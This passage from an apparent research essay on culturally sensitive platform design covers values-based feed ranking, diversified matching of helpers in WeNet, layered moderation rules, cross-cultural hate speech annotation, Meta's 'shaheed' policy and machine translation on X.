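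Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared three ways of ranking posts on Twitter (now X). Engagement ranking showed users more posts that were emotionally charged and hostile to other political groups than a chronological feed did. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry and hostile content but may have strengthened echo chambers, where people mostly see views they already hold.

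A platform can use both behavior and explicit settings as evidence of users' values, but give them different weights. Some behavior is also better evidence than other behavior. Saving a post or following its author is a better sign of approval than an angry reply. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest a button that lets users mark a post as fitting their values. When clicks and explicit settings conflict, the settings should usually win, because users can see and correct them. This won't help people who never open the settings, and Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023) points out that very few users change defaults. Most people's feeds will therefore depend on the default weights.

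### A larger library of values

Nineteen values may be too few to cover what people want from a feed, and some of Schwartz's terms are hard to understand. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) offers 78 values instead. The researchers began with 145 values from six sources, including general theories of psychology and studies of what people value on Reddit and on the Chinese network Weibo. They dropped values that a model couldn't identify in a single post and merged those that usually appeared together. A browser extension ranks X posts much as before, except that a model scores each value as 0, 1 or 2.

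Of 12 people who tried both the full library and a single source, 10 preferred the library. In a larger experiment, 257 people used either the library or one of the six sources. Even the least popular value in the library attracted 31.8 percent of those with access to it, which suggests people's wishes vary widely. But only 44 people used the full library, and many presumably tried out settings because the task asked them to.

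All of these participants lived in the United States too, and their average weights would make a poor worldwide default. "Collectivism" was among the values they most often moved down, at 43.2 percent, the same share as for spam and bots, followed by "adherence to norms" at 40.9 percent. A platform that copied these preferences would make posts about family duty harder to find in places where many people want them.

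The library also reflects its source material. The researchers merged two values if their scores had a correlation of at least 0.6 in posts from 100 X users' feeds, but values that go together in those feeds might not elsewhere. Respect for elders and religious devotion, for example, could appear in the same posts in one country but not in another. Some participants who were given values from only one source asked for values that were missing from the full library too, including "queerness" and "cultural values". Kolluri and colleagues suggest letting users and communities add their own.

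A larger library makes it easier to find a suitable value but harder to see conflicts between values. Schwartz's smaller set is arranged in a circle that shows which values conflict, but Alexandria has no such structure. This advantage is partly theoretical, since the sliders in the experiment moved independently and did not warn users about conflicts.

Neither method can directly promote variety. Alexandria had to leave out "Diversity of Content" because a single post can't have it. Twenty excellent posts about the same festival could all get high totals and fill the screen. To prevent this, the software has to evaluate the list as a whole, which matching systems can also do.

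### Moving hostile posts down

Users of these tools chose their own weights. A platform can also change a ranking for a social purpose, such as reducing hostility between groups. The best-known test of this is an experiment by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025).

The team recruited 1,256 US Democrats and Republicans before the 2024 election. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence and distrust of other people. The software counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. For a week, a browser extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and added more of them near the top for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

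Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that moving hostile posts down made people 2.11 points warmer than the control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Adding such posts made people 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties, but two points on a 100-point scale is a small shift, and the intervals allow for an even smaller one.

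Participants also felt less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, but there was no significant difference in emotions after the experiment. Time on X, reposts and likes did not change significantly either. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that they moved posts instead of removing them because of concerns about censorship. Moving a post is different from removing it, but people in the calmer group saw about 91 percent fewer hostile posts than their control group, so moving a post down can have nearly the same effect as hiding it.

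Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, notes that the experiment was too short to show whether the effect lasts. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test of five new rankings, over six months, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. Together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points. A broader index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. That is a tiny change for any one person, but a platform can apply a ranking to all its users at once.

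Two of the five rankings each had a significant effect on that index. One moved constructive posts up and insulting or outraged posts down, and the other added news from reliable sources with varied politics. Overall, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their empathy for the other party did not measurably change. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X. The two experiments make it likely that changing the ranking can reduce hostility a little, at least while the new ranking is running.

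It is much less clear that this would work between religions or cultures. Hostility between American political parties involves two familiar sides, and there are established survey questions for measuring it. On a multicultural platform, somebody would have to define hostility for many pairs of groups. If members of a small religion post angrily about harassment, a model might mistake their complaint for an attack on the majority, and ranking it lower would protect the harassers. Before an operator uses such a model, members of each group should label the same sample of posts, and the operator should check whose posts lose readers.

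### How WeNet ranked possible helpers

Matching people has higher stakes than ranking posts, because the software chooses who learns something about the person asking. The worst result of a bad ranking is often an annoying feed.

In WeNet's chat app, users chose a subject for their question, such as hobbies or studies, and any limits on who would see it. Michael and colleagues explain that the platform combined this information to rank other members, then asked them to reply. Each community's norms determined how to interpret a request. "People nearby", for example, could mean something different in a neighbourhood group than in a group of university graduates.

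The best helper is not always the most similar person. Someone who wants to learn to cook needs someone who shares that interest but already has the skill. A religious doubter might want someone who grew up in the same faith but is now comfortable discussing doubt. A single overall distance between two profiles can't represent either request, so the software has to treat each trait separately.

WeNet's profiles could also record a person's social context, including how often and in what way they have interacted with others. This can make matching more useful, since someone who gave a thoughtful answer last month may do so again. But it also makes earlier choices influence later ones.

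### How filters narrow a circle

Michael and colleagues warn of a "vicious spiral" in which personal filters shape a user's contacts, and those contacts then shape later matches. A small preference can grow quickly this way. Suppose half the members of a community share the asker's beliefs, so the odds of choosing a similar reader are initially 1 to 1. If each round of successful contact raises those odds by half, the share of similar readers changes as follows:

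| Rounds of contact | Odds of a similar reader | Share of similar readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |

The asker never requested a circle that was 88 percent like-minded. Michael and colleagues suggest that the spiral could happen but did not measure it, and real users might get bored and look for new people. In WeNet's pilots, many students actively sought people who differed from them, which gives some reason for hope. An operator can check for narrowing by tracking how varied each user's readers are over time.

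The project team considered rewarding users for not adding unnecessary filters. This is less intrusive than overriding the filters, but unnecessary filters are hard to identify with software. A woman who asks for female readers may be following a habit or avoiding a particular man, and the reward would pressure her to drop the filter in either case.

### Mixing the list

WeNet's main remedy was to mix the ranking by one or more traits that each community chose. The traits could be visible, such as age and sex, or invisible, such as skills and beliefs.

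*Representation Online Matters* (2023) describes two methods that Pinterest used to mix ranked lists and show images of people with more varied skin tones. The simpler method, round-robin, divides the candidates into groups by a trait, then takes the best remaining candidate from each group in turn. If a question has three places for readers and the three best-suited are all doubters, round-robin would choose the best-suited doubter, the best-suited devout reader and then the second-best-suited doubter.

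The other method, a determinantal point process, scores sets of candidates instead of individuals. A set does well if its members are suitable but unlike each other. For two candidates, a common form of the score is:

score = a² × b² × (1 − s²)

Here a and b are the candidates' suitability and s is their similarity, all from 0 to 1. Two readers with a suitability of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 get a score of about 0.24. If we replace one of them with a reader whose suitability is 0.7 and whose similarity to the other is only 0.2, the score rises to about 0.38. The software would therefore favor the second pair, which is more varied but somewhat less suitable. Designers can adjust how much suitability to give up for variety.

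Neither calculation determines which traits to mix. Michael and colleagues reject the general rule that a fair platform should diversify by visible traits as much as possible and leave invisible ones alone because people need to select for skills. Someone may have good reason to seek a group that shares a visible trait. For example, a student who wears a headscarf may want advice about job interviews from others who do, and mixing by ethnicity or dress would defeat the purpose. But a question about a new hobby might get more interesting answers if the software mixes people's beliefs or backgrounds.

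Diversification can also overwork minorities. Suppose a community of 1,000 has 50 members from a small religion, and each question goes to five people, one of them from that religion. With 100 questions a week, those 50 members would each receive two on average, and everyone else about 0.4. People who joined to get help could end up explaining their religion to strangers every week. A limit on the number of requests each member receives would prevent this, though some questions would then go to less varied groups.

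Mixing people by belief also requires a record of their beliefs, which carries legal and personal risks. A community could avoid keeping that record by mixing people from different fields of study or people who haven't been in contact before. These substitutes are weaker, but they still interrupt the spiral.

Michael and colleagues report that researchers have also studied how users perceive variety in a ranking. Such studies help show whether users notice the mixing, but not whether it produces better or kinder answers. An operator could test that by sending some harmless questions to diversified lists and others to ordinary ones, then surveying askers and readers about the result.

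### Personal control and shared exposure

Feeds can spiral in a similar way. Kolluri and colleagues worry that people who set their own weights will create a values-based filter bubble and see only what fits their ideology. This would also harm others, because false stories about a small religion are harder to correct if nobody outside it sees its members' posts. But engagement ranking also creates bubbles, and users have less say in those, so giving people control may widen what they see.

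More exposure to the other side doesn't reliably reduce hostility, and what people see from another group seems to matter more than how much they see. Piccardi and colleagues cite two earlier field experiments, one in which exposure reduced hostility and one in which it increased it. Stray and colleagues tested a ranking that replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. It had no significant effect on polarisation and made people's experience of the platforms worse.

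Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can turn a value down, so that the amount of it in their feed stays within some range of what other users see. If Leo sets tradition to −1, the platform might keep the amount of tradition in his feed at or above the 10th percentile across all feeds. But the limit depends on the population. If at least a tenth of feeds contain no posts about tradition, the 10th percentile is zero and the limit does nothing for the devout minority. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also suggest using a bridging method to add posts that express different values but have broad appeal.

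A reasonable compromise for feeds is to let users' weights decide most of the order and reserve a few labelled places for well-received posts from outside their usual circle. Users can easily scroll past the ones that don't interest them. These places should not go to posts that attack the reader's own group, because insulting readers is not a useful way to expose them to other circles.

The same compromise would be dangerous in matching if the software treated every filter as a preference. An asker who prefers answers from like-minded people may lose little by receiving one from somebody different. But excluding the congregation is a refusal, so the software should apply such exclusions, and the readers' own settings, before it mixes the remaining names. If too few are left, it should tell the asker and offer to wait for more readers rather than relax the rule.

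## Common rules, community rules and the protection of dissenters

Matching software can follow every user's refusals and still deliver a threat, because it controls who reads a message, not what the message may say. A platform therefore also needs rules of conduct, and people from different cultures won't agree on all of them. Authority over moderation can be divided into three layers: minimum rules for everyone, rules set by each community, and filters set by each user. Reddit has worked roughly like this for years, with site-wide rules, volunteer moderators who set each forum's rules, and tools for blocking other users.

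### A test for each layer

To decide where a rule belongs, an operator can ask what the affected person could do without it. If hiding the post would solve the problem, a personal filter is enough. If it wouldn't, but people who dislike how a group behaves can easily go elsewhere, the group can set the rule. If the harm is serious and neither hiding the post nor leaving the group would prevent it, the rule should be a common rule for the whole platform.

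| Case | Is hiding the post enough? | Is leaving the group enough? | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member finds jokes about priests tasteless | Yes | No need to leave | Personal filter |
| Jokes about priests fill a group meant for prayer | No, because they still disrupt the group | Yes, jokers can easily find another group | Community rule |
| A member threatens to tell a doubter's family | No | No | Common floor |
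| Moderators publish the names of people who left their group | No | No | Common floor |

The last case shows that the floor has to bind communities and their moderators as well as individual users.

The test doesn't determine which harms are serious. Human rights standards can help, though a parent who fears for a child's soul may disagree with the result. The common rules also have to work in every language on the platform, so they should include only those that moderators in different countries can apply in much the same way.

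### Disagreement about offence

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) tested how far people in different countries agree about hate speech. People in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled the same 1,580 posts. The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2 percent of the posts. Even between two countries, the labels differed on as many as 26 percent. Everyone read the same English text, so translation can't explain the differences.

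Differences can be larger across languages. *XDecideBench* (2026), a test of models that choose between fixed options, uses a set of multilingual toxicity ratings in which local annotators gave an item the same label as the English annotators only 45.7 percent of the time. Some of this disagreement may come from differences between the groups of annotators rather than between cultures.

People's judgments also depend on whether a post is about their own group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated posts aimed at Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated posts aimed at Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A platform therefore can't correct for this by making its software stricter or more lenient for everybody. It can't simply ask "the community" either, since *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that members of targeted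 groups have varied attitudes towards reclaimed slurs (insults that members use about themselves), and that automated moderation fails to capture this variety. Such words are better left to community rules and personal filters, unless someone uses them in a threat.

Annotators disagree most about posts in the middle of the scale from normal to hateful. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analysed HateXplain, a dataset for training hate speech detectors, and found that 42.6 percent of disagreement between annotators was about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Annotators disagreed on 67.9 percent of offensive posts, compared with 35.5 percent of normal ones. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026), a much larger audit, found that annotators agreed most about extreme hate speech.

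There is good reason to limit the platform's common rules to things like threats and calls for violence. But members of a small religion may then face constant insults in any group where insults are allowed. An operator can reduce this harm by treating repeated insults against one person as harassment, even if no single post breaks the common rules.

*Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) compared online hate in three languages in Singapore and found that the targets varied with the language, while the ways of presenting them as a threat were largely shared. Common rules that apply across languages could therefore describe kinds of attack in general terms, while local moderators track who is being attacked and in what words. The finding depends on language models that labelled the posts, and the models disagreed about how much hate there was.

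### Languages with little training data

Even a rule that everyone accepts will protect people unequally if the moderation software works better in some languages than in others. The software can leave a threat up because it misses the meaning, or remove a harmless post because it recognises one word. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that speakers of poorly served languages face both errors. It cites AfriHate, a collection of datasets in 15 African languages, on which models' performance depended heavily on the language.

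*Think Outside the Data* (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts about moderation in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, which all have millions of speakers but little training data. It cites cases where companies failed to deal with ethnic hate speech in Swahili and removed Tamil news articles as dangerous.

The best-known early case is Myanmar. A 2018 Reuters investigation found that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015. Hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, spread on the platform before the army's 2017 campaign drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. UN investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading that hatred. Facebook also made the opposite mistake in 2017, when it began removing posts that contained "kalar", a slur often used against Muslims, and took down posts that criticised the slur too.

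More recent evidence suggests that staffing is part of the problem. Tonneau and colleagues started with all 375 million public tweets from 21 September 2022, shortly before Twitter changed owners. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 of them across eight languages. Five months later, about 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online. Removal rates didn't clearly differ between languages, though the sample could reveal only large differences. Twitter seems to have enforced its hate speech policy poorly in all eight languages.

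The software's ability to detect hate varied, and was especially poor in non-European languages. No model that Tonneau and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.1, could find most of the hate without also flagging many harmless tweets. But the models that gave each tweet a score ranked tweets well for human review. About half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2 percent with the highest scores.

The researchers then simulated what human reviewers could achieve with this help. With the staff numbers that Twitter had reported, reviewers could meaningfully reduce exposure to hate in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". Spanish and Portuguese have plenty of training data, so better models alone wouldn't fix this. About 1,000 moderators could greatly reduce exposure in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many.

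Newer models have not removed the difference between languages. On the toxicity ratings in *XDecideBench*, four specialised models did significantly worse than a simple guess based on how common each rating was, and the best did only slightly better than that guess. The study tested confidence thresholds, which make software act only when it is fairly sure. Thresholds chosen to keep errors at about 5 percent in English allowed error rates of 7.8 to 12.4 percent in German and French, and higher rates in a group of Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu. The task was to judge how two sentences relate, not to moderate posts, but platforms use thresholds in the same way, so an operator should set and test them separately for each language.

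Translating an English hate speech test isn't enough to test a mediating AI in other languages. Annotators for *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of hate speech tests for Southeast Asian languages, found that some insults had no Indonesian equivalent and that word-for-word translations often sounded unnatural. Two annotators from different Indonesian cities could also disagree about how formal a word was, so a platform needs testers from more than one place.

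### The word "shaheed"

Meta's treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed" shows what can go wrong when common rules rely on a translation. The company keeps a non-public list of dangerous people and organisations, based partly on US government lists. Its rules prohibited praise of anyone on the most serious part of the list. Meta translated "shaheed" as "martyr" and presumed that any post using the word for a listed person was praise.

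The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation and gets its funding from the company through a trust, examined this rule. Its *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) explains that people also use the word for those who die in accidents, wars, natural disasters or terrorist attacks. It can also be a first name. New Zealand's government used the plural for the victims of the Christchurch mosque shooting.

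Meta normally let people report on listed individuals, discuss them neutrally or condemn them, but it made no such exceptions for "shaheed". In one of the Board's examples, Meta would remove a resident's complaint about the state of a road because the road is named after a listed person and its name includes the honorific. Meta also penalized users severely for such posts, and they could lose their accounts as a result. According to Meta, "shaheed" probably caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

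The company had begun reviewing the rule in 2020 but could not agree on a new one. In February 2023 it asked the Board to consider three options:

- Keep removing every post that called a listed person "shaheed".
- Allow the word in reporting, neutral discussion or condemnation, if the post contained no other praise and no sign of violence.
- Allow the word in any post that contained no other praise and no sign of violence.

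The Board received 101 public comments, 72 of them from the United States and Canada and only one from Central and South Asia. It also held discussions with people from Southwest Asia and North Africa, sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. Some groups feared that a looser rule would help terrorists recruit or encourage violence against Jews. Others described how the ban silenced journalists and people documenting human rights abuses.

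The Board was finishing its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. It delayed publication and commissioned a study of how people were using the word. Only two of more than 12,000 public posts supported Hamas. The study shows how common harmless uses are, but it doesn't measure how often Meta wrongly removed posts under its rule. Nearly all the posts described Palestinian casualties without mentioning a listed person or organisation, so the ban didn't apply to them, and the researchers couldn't see posts that Meta had already removed.

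On 26 March 2024 the Board published its opinion that the ban was disproportionate. It accepted that preventing violence was a legitimate aim. But it found no research showing that the word itself caused violence, although individual cases linked a desire for martyrdom to violent acts. The burden fell mostly on Arabic speakers and on speakers of other languages that had borrowed the word, many of them Muslims. A narrower rule could still catch posts with a clearer connection to harm.

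The Board recommended a rule close to Meta's third option. Meta should remove a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" only if it breaks another rule or contains one of three signs of violence:

- a picture of a weapon
- a statement of intent to use or carry a weapon, or support for doing so
- a reference to an attack or other violent event on Meta's list

Even then, Meta should allow reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation.

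Meta had proposed six signs of violence, so it tested the shorter list of three on real posts from places where people often used "shaheed". According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), the three signs caught the most potentially harmful posts without restricting speech disproportionately. On 2 July 2024, Meta agreed to adopt the new rule. According to the Oversight Board, Meta accepted five of its seven recommendations in full and two in part.

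The digital rights group SMEX welcomed the opinion but called Meta's response vague and criticised the company for still not disclosing its list of dangerous people. Meta also declined to publish how accurately its software enforces the policy in each language, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether Arabic speakers still have more harmless posts removed than others. CyberWell's *Shaheed* argues, by contrast, that a looser rule lets prohibited content remain online. Missing a recruitment post could do far more damage than removing a complaint about a road. That justifies looking closely for recruitment, but the word "shaheed" alone is poor evidence of it.

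The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) states that the daily number of posts containing the word and having more than 50,000 views was 19.5 percent higher between October 2024 and April 2025, after the rule changed, than between March and August 2024. This fits the view that the old rule had been suppressing speech. But different events in the two periods may also have affected the number, and the figure doesn't show how many of the additional posts praised violence.

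Community rules couldn't have solved this problem, because the ban applied in every Arabic-speaking group. A better common rule would prohibit an act, such as celebrating an attack, and treat words only as evidence of it. Such a rule would be harder to enforce. Meta worried, for example, about how reviewers would recognise neutral discussion in a post with a photo of a listed man holding a gun. Reviewers would need to know the language and have time to read the whole post.

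### Minorities inside minorities

Leaving more decisions to communities would prevent some mistakes by distant companies, but it would also give more power to whoever runs each community. In her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin asked whether special rights for cultural groups might harm the women in them. Many customs concern marriage, sex and the home, so protecting a culture can mean protecting men's control over women. Outsiders may not notice this control because much of it happens in private, and older men often speak for the group. Okin thought women, especially younger women, should take part in any negotiations over group rights.

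The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri replied that Okin was judging other religions from outside and overlooking women who interpret their own traditions. Her reply is a fair warning against assuming that devout women need rescue, but it is also a reason for a platform to consult the women themselves and not only a congregation's elders.

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka distinguished external protections, which shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, from internal restrictions, which limit members' freedom to question or abandon the group's customs. He thought liberals should support some external protections but reject internal restrictions, because he valued a culture as a source of options and thought people need to be able to reconsider the options they have chosen. One internal restriction he cited was a Pueblo community's denial of housing benefits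 to members who had become Protestants, in the United States.

On a platform, letting a devotional group keep out strangers who come to mock it is an external protection. Punishing a member for asking an outsider about religious doubt is an internal restriction. A rule such as "No criticism of the faith in this group" does both, because it keeps mockers out but also silences members who have doubts. The platform can allow the group to enforce this rule on its own board and refuse to enforce it anywhere else. Moderators should also check whom the rule affects in practice, since a rule that mostly removes members' questions does little to protect the group from outsiders.

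Okin objected that Kymlicka's distinction misses unwritten restrictions. A group might have no rule against doubt, yet a member who expresses it could get calls from several relatives that evening. A platform can't prevent family pressure and shouldn't monitor private calls for it, but it can avoid making the pressure easier, for example by not showing relatives which groups someone has joined.

In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas treated cultural groups as associations whose authority depends on their members' willingness to stay. He argued that outsiders should tolerate even illiberal groups as long as members are free to leave and have a wider society to join. He accepted that members could lose a great deal by leaving, but didn't think this made them unfree to go.

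This view appeals to an operator who doesn't want to rule on the theology of thousands of groups. It also limits the power of a central authority, which can be wrong about other people's customs, as Meta was about "shaheed". But in a 2002 article Okin pointed out that girls with little schooling who marry young are often the least able to leave. Many dissenters also don't want to leave. A student who doubts a doctrine may still love the festivals, and would lose them by leaving.

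### Leaving when friends and family stay

Leaving a group on a platform takes one click, but what a member loses depends on the design. Suppose a doubter has 120 contacts, 90 of whom belong to the congregation's group. If contacts are separate from groups, the doubter loses only access to the group's posts. If people can message each other only through the group, a doubter who leaves can no longer message three-quarters of those contacts.

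Leaving can also reveal what the person wanted to hide. A notice that someone has left the prayer group may start the conversation the doubter feared. WhatsApp announced in 2022 that it would notify only a group's administrators when someone left. This helps if the administrators are strangers, but less if one of them is the doubter's uncle. A doubter may be safer staying in the group and silently hiding its messages, so few departures don't prove that members are content.

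Closing an account is a bigger step. EU law lets people take a copy of the data they have provided, but their friends stay on the platform. If classmates arrange study groups there and a grandmother posts family photos there, a person who leaves misses both because everyone else has stayed. Kukathas could say that this person is still free to go, but the operator can't treat a decision to stay as approval of the rules.

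The right to leave works better for a photography club than for a group that includes someone's family. For closer groups, the common rules should also protect people who stay. They could prohibit moderators from publishing the names of former members, demanding to see private messages or punishing people for what they ask elsewhere on the platform. A religious group should still be able to remove someone from its own discussion board for publicly rejecting its faith, because freedom of association includes choosing whom to worship with. But that freedom doesn't extend to revealing the person's views to an employer or a violent relative.

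### Balancing inclusion and protection

A dissenter needs contact with people outside the community but also protection from some of them. Helm and colleagues argue that an operator can't meet both needs by maximising diversity, because diversity is a means and not an end. It is good when it brings people into a conversation, spreads knowledge or increases tolerance, but harmful when it exposes a vulnerable person to abuse.

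Limiting diversity in one conversation can even increase it across the platform. Someone who wants to ask about a mental health problem may stay silent if anyone could reply. Michael and colleagues observe that a smaller group of respondents can give that person access to more help by making it safe to ask.

Whether the protection or the inclusion argument of Helm and colleagues applies depends mainly on the sphere of social life a request belongs to, an idea they take loosely from Michael Walzer:

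| Sphere | May the asker or the system limit who receives a request? |
|---|---|
| Leisure, sport and art | Yes, though it may exclude people |
| Economy, politics and education | No, because these involve shared resources |
| Religion, health and psychology | Yes, the system must do so to protect people |

They also allow limits when a request needs particular skills or concerns a certain group. If a request violates a basic ethical principle, there is no need to decide who should receive it.

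These rules came from analysing four scenarios based on requests in the first chat pilot and two invented ones about misuse, not from measuring which limits helped people. Helm and colleagues accept that the spheres overlap. Sorting requests by topic alone would overprotect someone who asks which temple has the best music and could underprotect someone who asks, "How can I apply to study abroad without my parents finding out?" That question is about education, but it could harm the asker as much as a question about religious doubt if the wrong person read it. The protection rule covers requests that are sensitive because of the asker's culture or circumstances, but the software often won't have that information unless the asker provides it.

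Powerful members can also misuse the idea of protection. Elders might say that the congregation needs a safe space from doubters, and then bar the doubters from a noticeboard that advertises scholarships. The case for protection applies to people whom exposure would harm, so it doesn't support this exclusion.

### How WeNet handled sensitive questions

The WeNet team had to make these choices quickly when students began asking strangers about religion, marriage and suicide. Helm reports that automatically detecting sensitive questions would have seemed the ideal solution, but the consortium didn't have enough expertise in language technology, and some pilots used languages with few software resources, such as Jopara, a mixture of Guaraní and Spanish spoken in Paraguay. The ethics team also objected that a central system would have had to decide what counted as sensitive in several cultures.

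The chat app let the asker mark a question as sensitive. It then advised caution and pointed to university counselling services where these existed. The asker could also submit the question anonymously and limit who could read it.

In exit surveys and focus groups, users appreciated the flag and the chance to take part anonymously, and some saw the flag as a sign that the designers cared about ethics. These responses don't show that the flag protected anyone. Askers have to recognise a danger before they can mark it, and students who have never discussed religion outside a tolerant circle may not realise that a stranger could expose them. Anonymity also fails if the question mentions a small village or an unusual job, and narrowing the audience may exclude the only person who could have helped.

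Helm calls the solution "not satisfactory". A student who asks, "Do you sometimes think about suicide?" may need a trained person immediately, and the student who receives the question may also be vulnerable. The ethics team wanted round-the-clock helplines and multilingual teams to handle sensitive requests and complaints, but the project had no budget for either. For a question about religious doubt, such a team could have included someone who knew what exposure might mean in a conservative Indian family, but one more person would then have been able to see the question.

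A language model available in 2026 could notice when a question seems sensitive, ask whether the writer wants to be anonymous and point out details that might identify them. This would help people who don't think to use the flag. The model should usually only suggest anonymity, because it may misread the language and because automatically hiding every question about doubt would leave doubters as isolated as before. But if there are signs that someone's life is in immediate danger, a trained person should step in.

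### When a common practice should not be promoted

Dissenters may also need protection from activities that most people around them enjoy. Schelenz and colleagues, for example, cite research describing binge drinking as an organising principle of student social life. A platform that treated it as a shared interest might match heavy drinkers with each other and recommend their events to newcomers. Students who don't drink, perhaps for religious reasons or because they are recovering from addiction, would then find it harder to meet people.

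Schelenz and colleagues say that any limits on promoting a practice such as heavy drinking should be transparent, whether designers or the community choose them. The case for not promoting it is strong, since it is a public health problem and students can easily find it without help. But adults may choose to drink, so the platform has no good reason to remove an invitation to a pub. It can leave the invitation up without using heavy drinking to match people or recommending the event to everyone. The common floor of rules would cover pressuring someone to drink a dangerous amount.

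An operator could misuse the same reasoning against a minority. Someone who dislikes religious fasting might call it unhealthy and ask the platform to stop recommending Ramadan events. The operator should therefore require evidence of serious harm and apply the same standard to practices that most of its users enjoy. By that standard, it has a much better case for not recommending a drinking contest than for hiding an evening meal that ends a day's fast.

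## Translating, rewriting and judging messages between cultures

Besides enforcing rules about who may receive a message and what it may say, a mediating AI can translate the message, suggest different wording, or tell onlookers who is right. When it does, it takes part in the conversation, and the sender and the reader may want different things from it.

Suppose a devout user replies in Hindi to the student's question about religious doubt: "Only a fool asks strangers about God. Talk to your grandmother." The user wants the insult to sting. The student, who reads the reply in English, might prefer the advice without the insult, or might want to know what kind of person is answering.

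### What a translation has to settle

Hindi has three common words for "you". *Āp* is respectful, *tum* is familiar, and *tū* is for intimates, for God, and for people the speaker wants to put down. English has one word for all three, so the contempt in a stranger's *tū* is lost in translation. Software translating "Do you sometimes doubt religion?" into Hindi has to choose among the three, and a poor choice can make a polite question sound insolent to an older reader.

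Irony can be lost even when the words are translated accurately. "Wonderful, another sermon" may read as praise. The software could add a note that the writer is probably being sarcastic, but a mistaken note would make sincere thanks look like mockery.

The choice of name in a translation can imply support for one side of a dispute. South Korea controls a group of islets that it calls Dokdo, and Japan claims them as Takeshima. The OECD's *Google Translate Mistranslates Korean Cultural Terms, Causing Controversy* (2026) reports public anger in South Korea after Google's software changed "Dokdo" to "Takeshima" and "kimchi" to the name of a Chinese dish. If a Korean writer's post is translated for readers abroad with "Takeshima" in place of "Dokdo", the writer appears to accept Japan's claim. Keeping the writer's name for the place and explaining it in brackets would avoid this.

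A translation can also create an unintended insult. WeNet's trial between Greek Cypriots and Turkish Cypriots raised this worry, though Michael and colleagues don't report how often it happened. They note that such groups may not trust each other, which makes the same error more harmful. A reader who already expects hostility may blame the writer for odd wording that a friend would probably blame on the software. An app for divided communities could let readers ask the writer "Did you mean this?" before they reply or report the message.

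### Automatic translation on X

X tried translation between strangers on a far larger scale. In 2025 it replaced Google Translate with Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, but readers still usually had to press a button to translate a post. In late March 2026, X began translating posts automatically for users in Japan and the United States, and on 7 April it extended this worldwide. Nikita Bier, then its head of product, called the launch "the largest cultural exchange event in history".

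Much of the early exchange was friendly. Unseen Japan's *Japanese Social Media Auto-Translation* describes a manga artist's post about American soldiers thrilled by the bacon at a Japanese barbecue restaurant. The post got about 24 million views, and former soldiers replied with their own memories. An American's post about southern barbecue went viral in Japan, according to Jiji Press' *U.S. Welcomes Growing Exchanges with Japan via X* (2026). The Asahi Shimbun's Vox Populi column *Shades of hope and danger in X’s automatic AI translation quirk* (2026) recounts a post that asked "my Japanese friends" whether they knew the southern habit of putting peanuts in cola. According to Asia Business Daily's *X's Automatic Translation Causes a Stir*, the newspaper also observed that some people were rethinking their views of countries they had thought they disliked.

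But the software also made things up. Yuu Kamiya, a Japanese-Brazilian author who speaks Japanese and Portuguese, complained in July that it displayed things nobody had written, and about 84,000 people liked the post. In one case the software replaced the title of a visual novel with that of an unrelated franchise. *Twitter’s “AI” translate feature is deep into hardcore pornography* (Holwerda, 2026) describes tame posts to which the translation added obscene descriptions.

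Japanese is especially difficult to translate because writers often leave out the subject. A post that says only "finally did it" could be about the writer, a friend or a politician. The English translation has to say who did it, and readers can't see that the software guessed.

The feature also showed foreign readers posts that people had written for a domestic audience. Kanon Aoki, a former television presenter, complained that a small minority's hostile posts were damaging foreigners' view of Japan (Al Bawaba, *X accused of ruining Japan's reputation by former TV presenter*, 2026). In October, after protests in France, Japanese and French-speaking users traded insults about immigration and racism (Allen, *Why French and Japanese X Users Declared War On Each Other*, 2026).

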